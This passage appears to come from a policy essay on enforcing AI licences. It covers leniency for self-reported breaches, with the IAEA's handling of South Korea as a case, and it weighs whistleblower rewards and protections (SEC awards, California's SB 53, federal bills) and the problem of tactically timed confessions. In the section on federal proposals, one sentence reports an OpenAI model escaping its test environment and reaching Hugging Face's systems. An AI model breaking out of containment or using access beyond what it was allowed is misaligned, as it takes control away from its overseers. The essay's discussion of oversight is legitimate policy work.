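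The disclosure was not entirely spontaneous. South Korea's Additional Protocol had taken effect that February. Inspectors had already found traces of plutonium in samples from the site of the 1982 experiment and had been asking about them. Before the protocol took effect, they had also asked to visit laser facilities, and South Korea had refused. The government had good reason to think that inspectors would find out about the experiments anyway.

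South Korea then gave inspectors access to sites, documents and scientists. In November 2004, the IAEA's Board of Governors expressed serious concern about the failure to report, but noted that the quantities were small, that there was no sign the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had cooperated. The Board made no formal finding of non-compliance and did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

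The IAEA's Board had found North Korea in non-compliance because it refused inspectors access. The Board's leniency towards South Korea gave other states a reason to cooperate, but critics thought the Board had been too lenient. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections at the time, later argued that the Board should have reported South Korea as non-compliant. He thought the Board should make such findings even when it was friendly to the state or considered the matter small.

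A company in South Korea's position might not qualify as a voluntary discloser under the Justice Department's policy, because officials were already asking questions, and might at best count as a "near miss". That would be a sensible result for an AI treaty too. Inspectors could formally record the breach, so that every state faced the same standard, and governments could then reduce the consequences for a state that had opened its laboratories.

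### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Whistleblowers matter for AI licences because staff often know the things that inspectors find hardest to check, such as a company's real forecast or an abandoned test. They also make companies more likely to confess. In the earlier example, a developer that had to give up its $500 million gain if it confessed would stay silent at a 20 percent chance of a penalty. If an angry engineer resigned and the chance rose to 50 percent, silence would cost the developer $750 million on average, more than the $500 million it would lose by confessing.

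The SEC runs the best-known reward programme. A person who voluntarily provides original information receives 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if the case leads to more than $1 million in sanctions. Violators' penalties finance the fund that pays the awards, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

The total the SEC awards to whistleblowers varies a lot from year to year. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Whistleblower Network News) reports that awards fell from $600 million in the 2023 financial year to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. They recovered to more than $158 million, awarded to 65 people, in 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). A few very large awards can dominate a year's total, so the total is a poor measure of how well the programme works.

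In 2025, the SEC paid whistleblower awards to 48 people and issued final orders denying them to 275, so about one claimant in seven succeeded. It received about 27,000 tips that year, and two people sent some 12,000 of them. An AI authority would get far fewer, but it would still need staff who could tell an informed tip from a complaint.

The SEC's rules also discourage employees from letting a fraud grow to earn a bigger reward. In 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It still rewarded those four, which is sensible because the people who know most about a false application may have helped to write it.

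An AI employee may have a lot to lose by speaking out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The SEC's average whistleblower award in 2025 was about $1.25 million, less than he stood to lose.

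Awards based on a percentage of small fines would give insiders little incentive to report. Thirty percent of SB 53's $1 million maximum fine is $300,000, and a single violation would not exceed the sanctions threshold for an SEC award. A $1 billion fine would produce an award of $100 million to $300 million at the SEC's rates of 10 to 30 percent. A licensing law could set a minimum award for information that stops a dangerous run, because the most useful tip may arrive before there is anything to fine.

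California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not reward them. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities, or responsible people inside the company, about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

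Late amendments limited the protection to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who books chips and notices that the declared compute is too low might not be covered. California's general labour law would probably still protect her if she reported a false statement that broke the law, but she would take a greater risk by warning about a danger that was not yet illegal. A licensing law should cover everyone who might see the evidence, including contractors and the staff of cloud companies.

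**Federal proposals.** U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. In June 2026, two of those senators proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The main difference from SB 53 is that the federal proposal protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is below California's catastrophic level and no law has been broken.

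Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this with an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an employee had warned a government body about that risk beforehand, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. The amendment also covers contractors. Both versions would bar agreements that force employees to take retaliation claims to private arbitration.

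The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, argues that companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). A separate House bill from October 2026 would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). None of these proposals would pay whistleblowers awards.

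Whistleblower protection is weak if an employee cannot prove why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and gave a different reason, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A licensing law could ease this problem by requiring the company to justify dismissing anyone who had recently reported a false declaration, and by letting staff report anonymously so that managers do not know whom to punish.

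Employees might also leak trade secrets or dangerous technical details while trying to expose a lie. The authority could reduce this risk with a secure channel and cleared staff, and the law could protect disclosures to the authority more strongly than disclosures to the press. This would fail if officials ignored a warning because their government wanted the model, so whistleblowers should also be able to go to a court or a legislative committee.

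### Tactical confessions

Opponents of leniency argue that companies will build it into their plans. A developer could submit a low forecast, start training early and confess after it had secured most of its head start. It could also wait to confess until an inspection was about to expose the lie, or admit to a wrong address while hiding a second training site.

The authority could take back whatever a company gained by lying, as the EPA and the Justice Department try to do, so that a planned confession isn't profitable. But by the earlier calculation, this discourages confession unless detection is likely or the fine is very large. The authority therefore has to set the terms of leniency to suit the rest of its enforcement. If inspections are weak and fines are low, lying is profitable whether or not the company confesses later, and a generous offer at least brings the truth out sooner.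 If enforcement is strong, the authority can recover the whole gain and still receive confessions.

Deadlines can discourage some of the waiting. A licensing body could waive the fine for a report made within 21 days of discovery, halve it for a later report made before any official inquiry, and reduce it only slightly after that. The rule about inquiries needs care where whistleblowers are involved, because a company may not know that an employee has already gone to the authority. JD Supra's *Department of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes that the Justice Department makes an exception for such cases. The department's 2025 policy let a company keep the full benefit if it reported within 120 days of receiving the same complaint internally. An AI authority would need a much shorter period for a training run that lasts 100 days.

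To discourage partial confessions, the authority could make the discount depend on completeness. The developer would have to search its other filings and attach the internal messages that show how the falsehood arose. It would lose the whole discount if inspectors later found something it had knowingly left out. A confession about a small matter would also prompt closer checks. If these raised the chance of exposing a separate violation that carries a $1 billion fine from 20 to 40 percent, the expected fine for that violation would rise by $200 million.

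Some companies would still time their confessions to their own advantage. Even then, the authority would have a signed account of what was false, which it could use to correct the licence and judge the developer's next application. A late confession is most useful before release, when the authority can still require new tests and stronger security. After release, and especially after the developer has published the weights, a confession can no longer prevent much of the harm, so there is little reason to reduce the penalty by more than a small amount.
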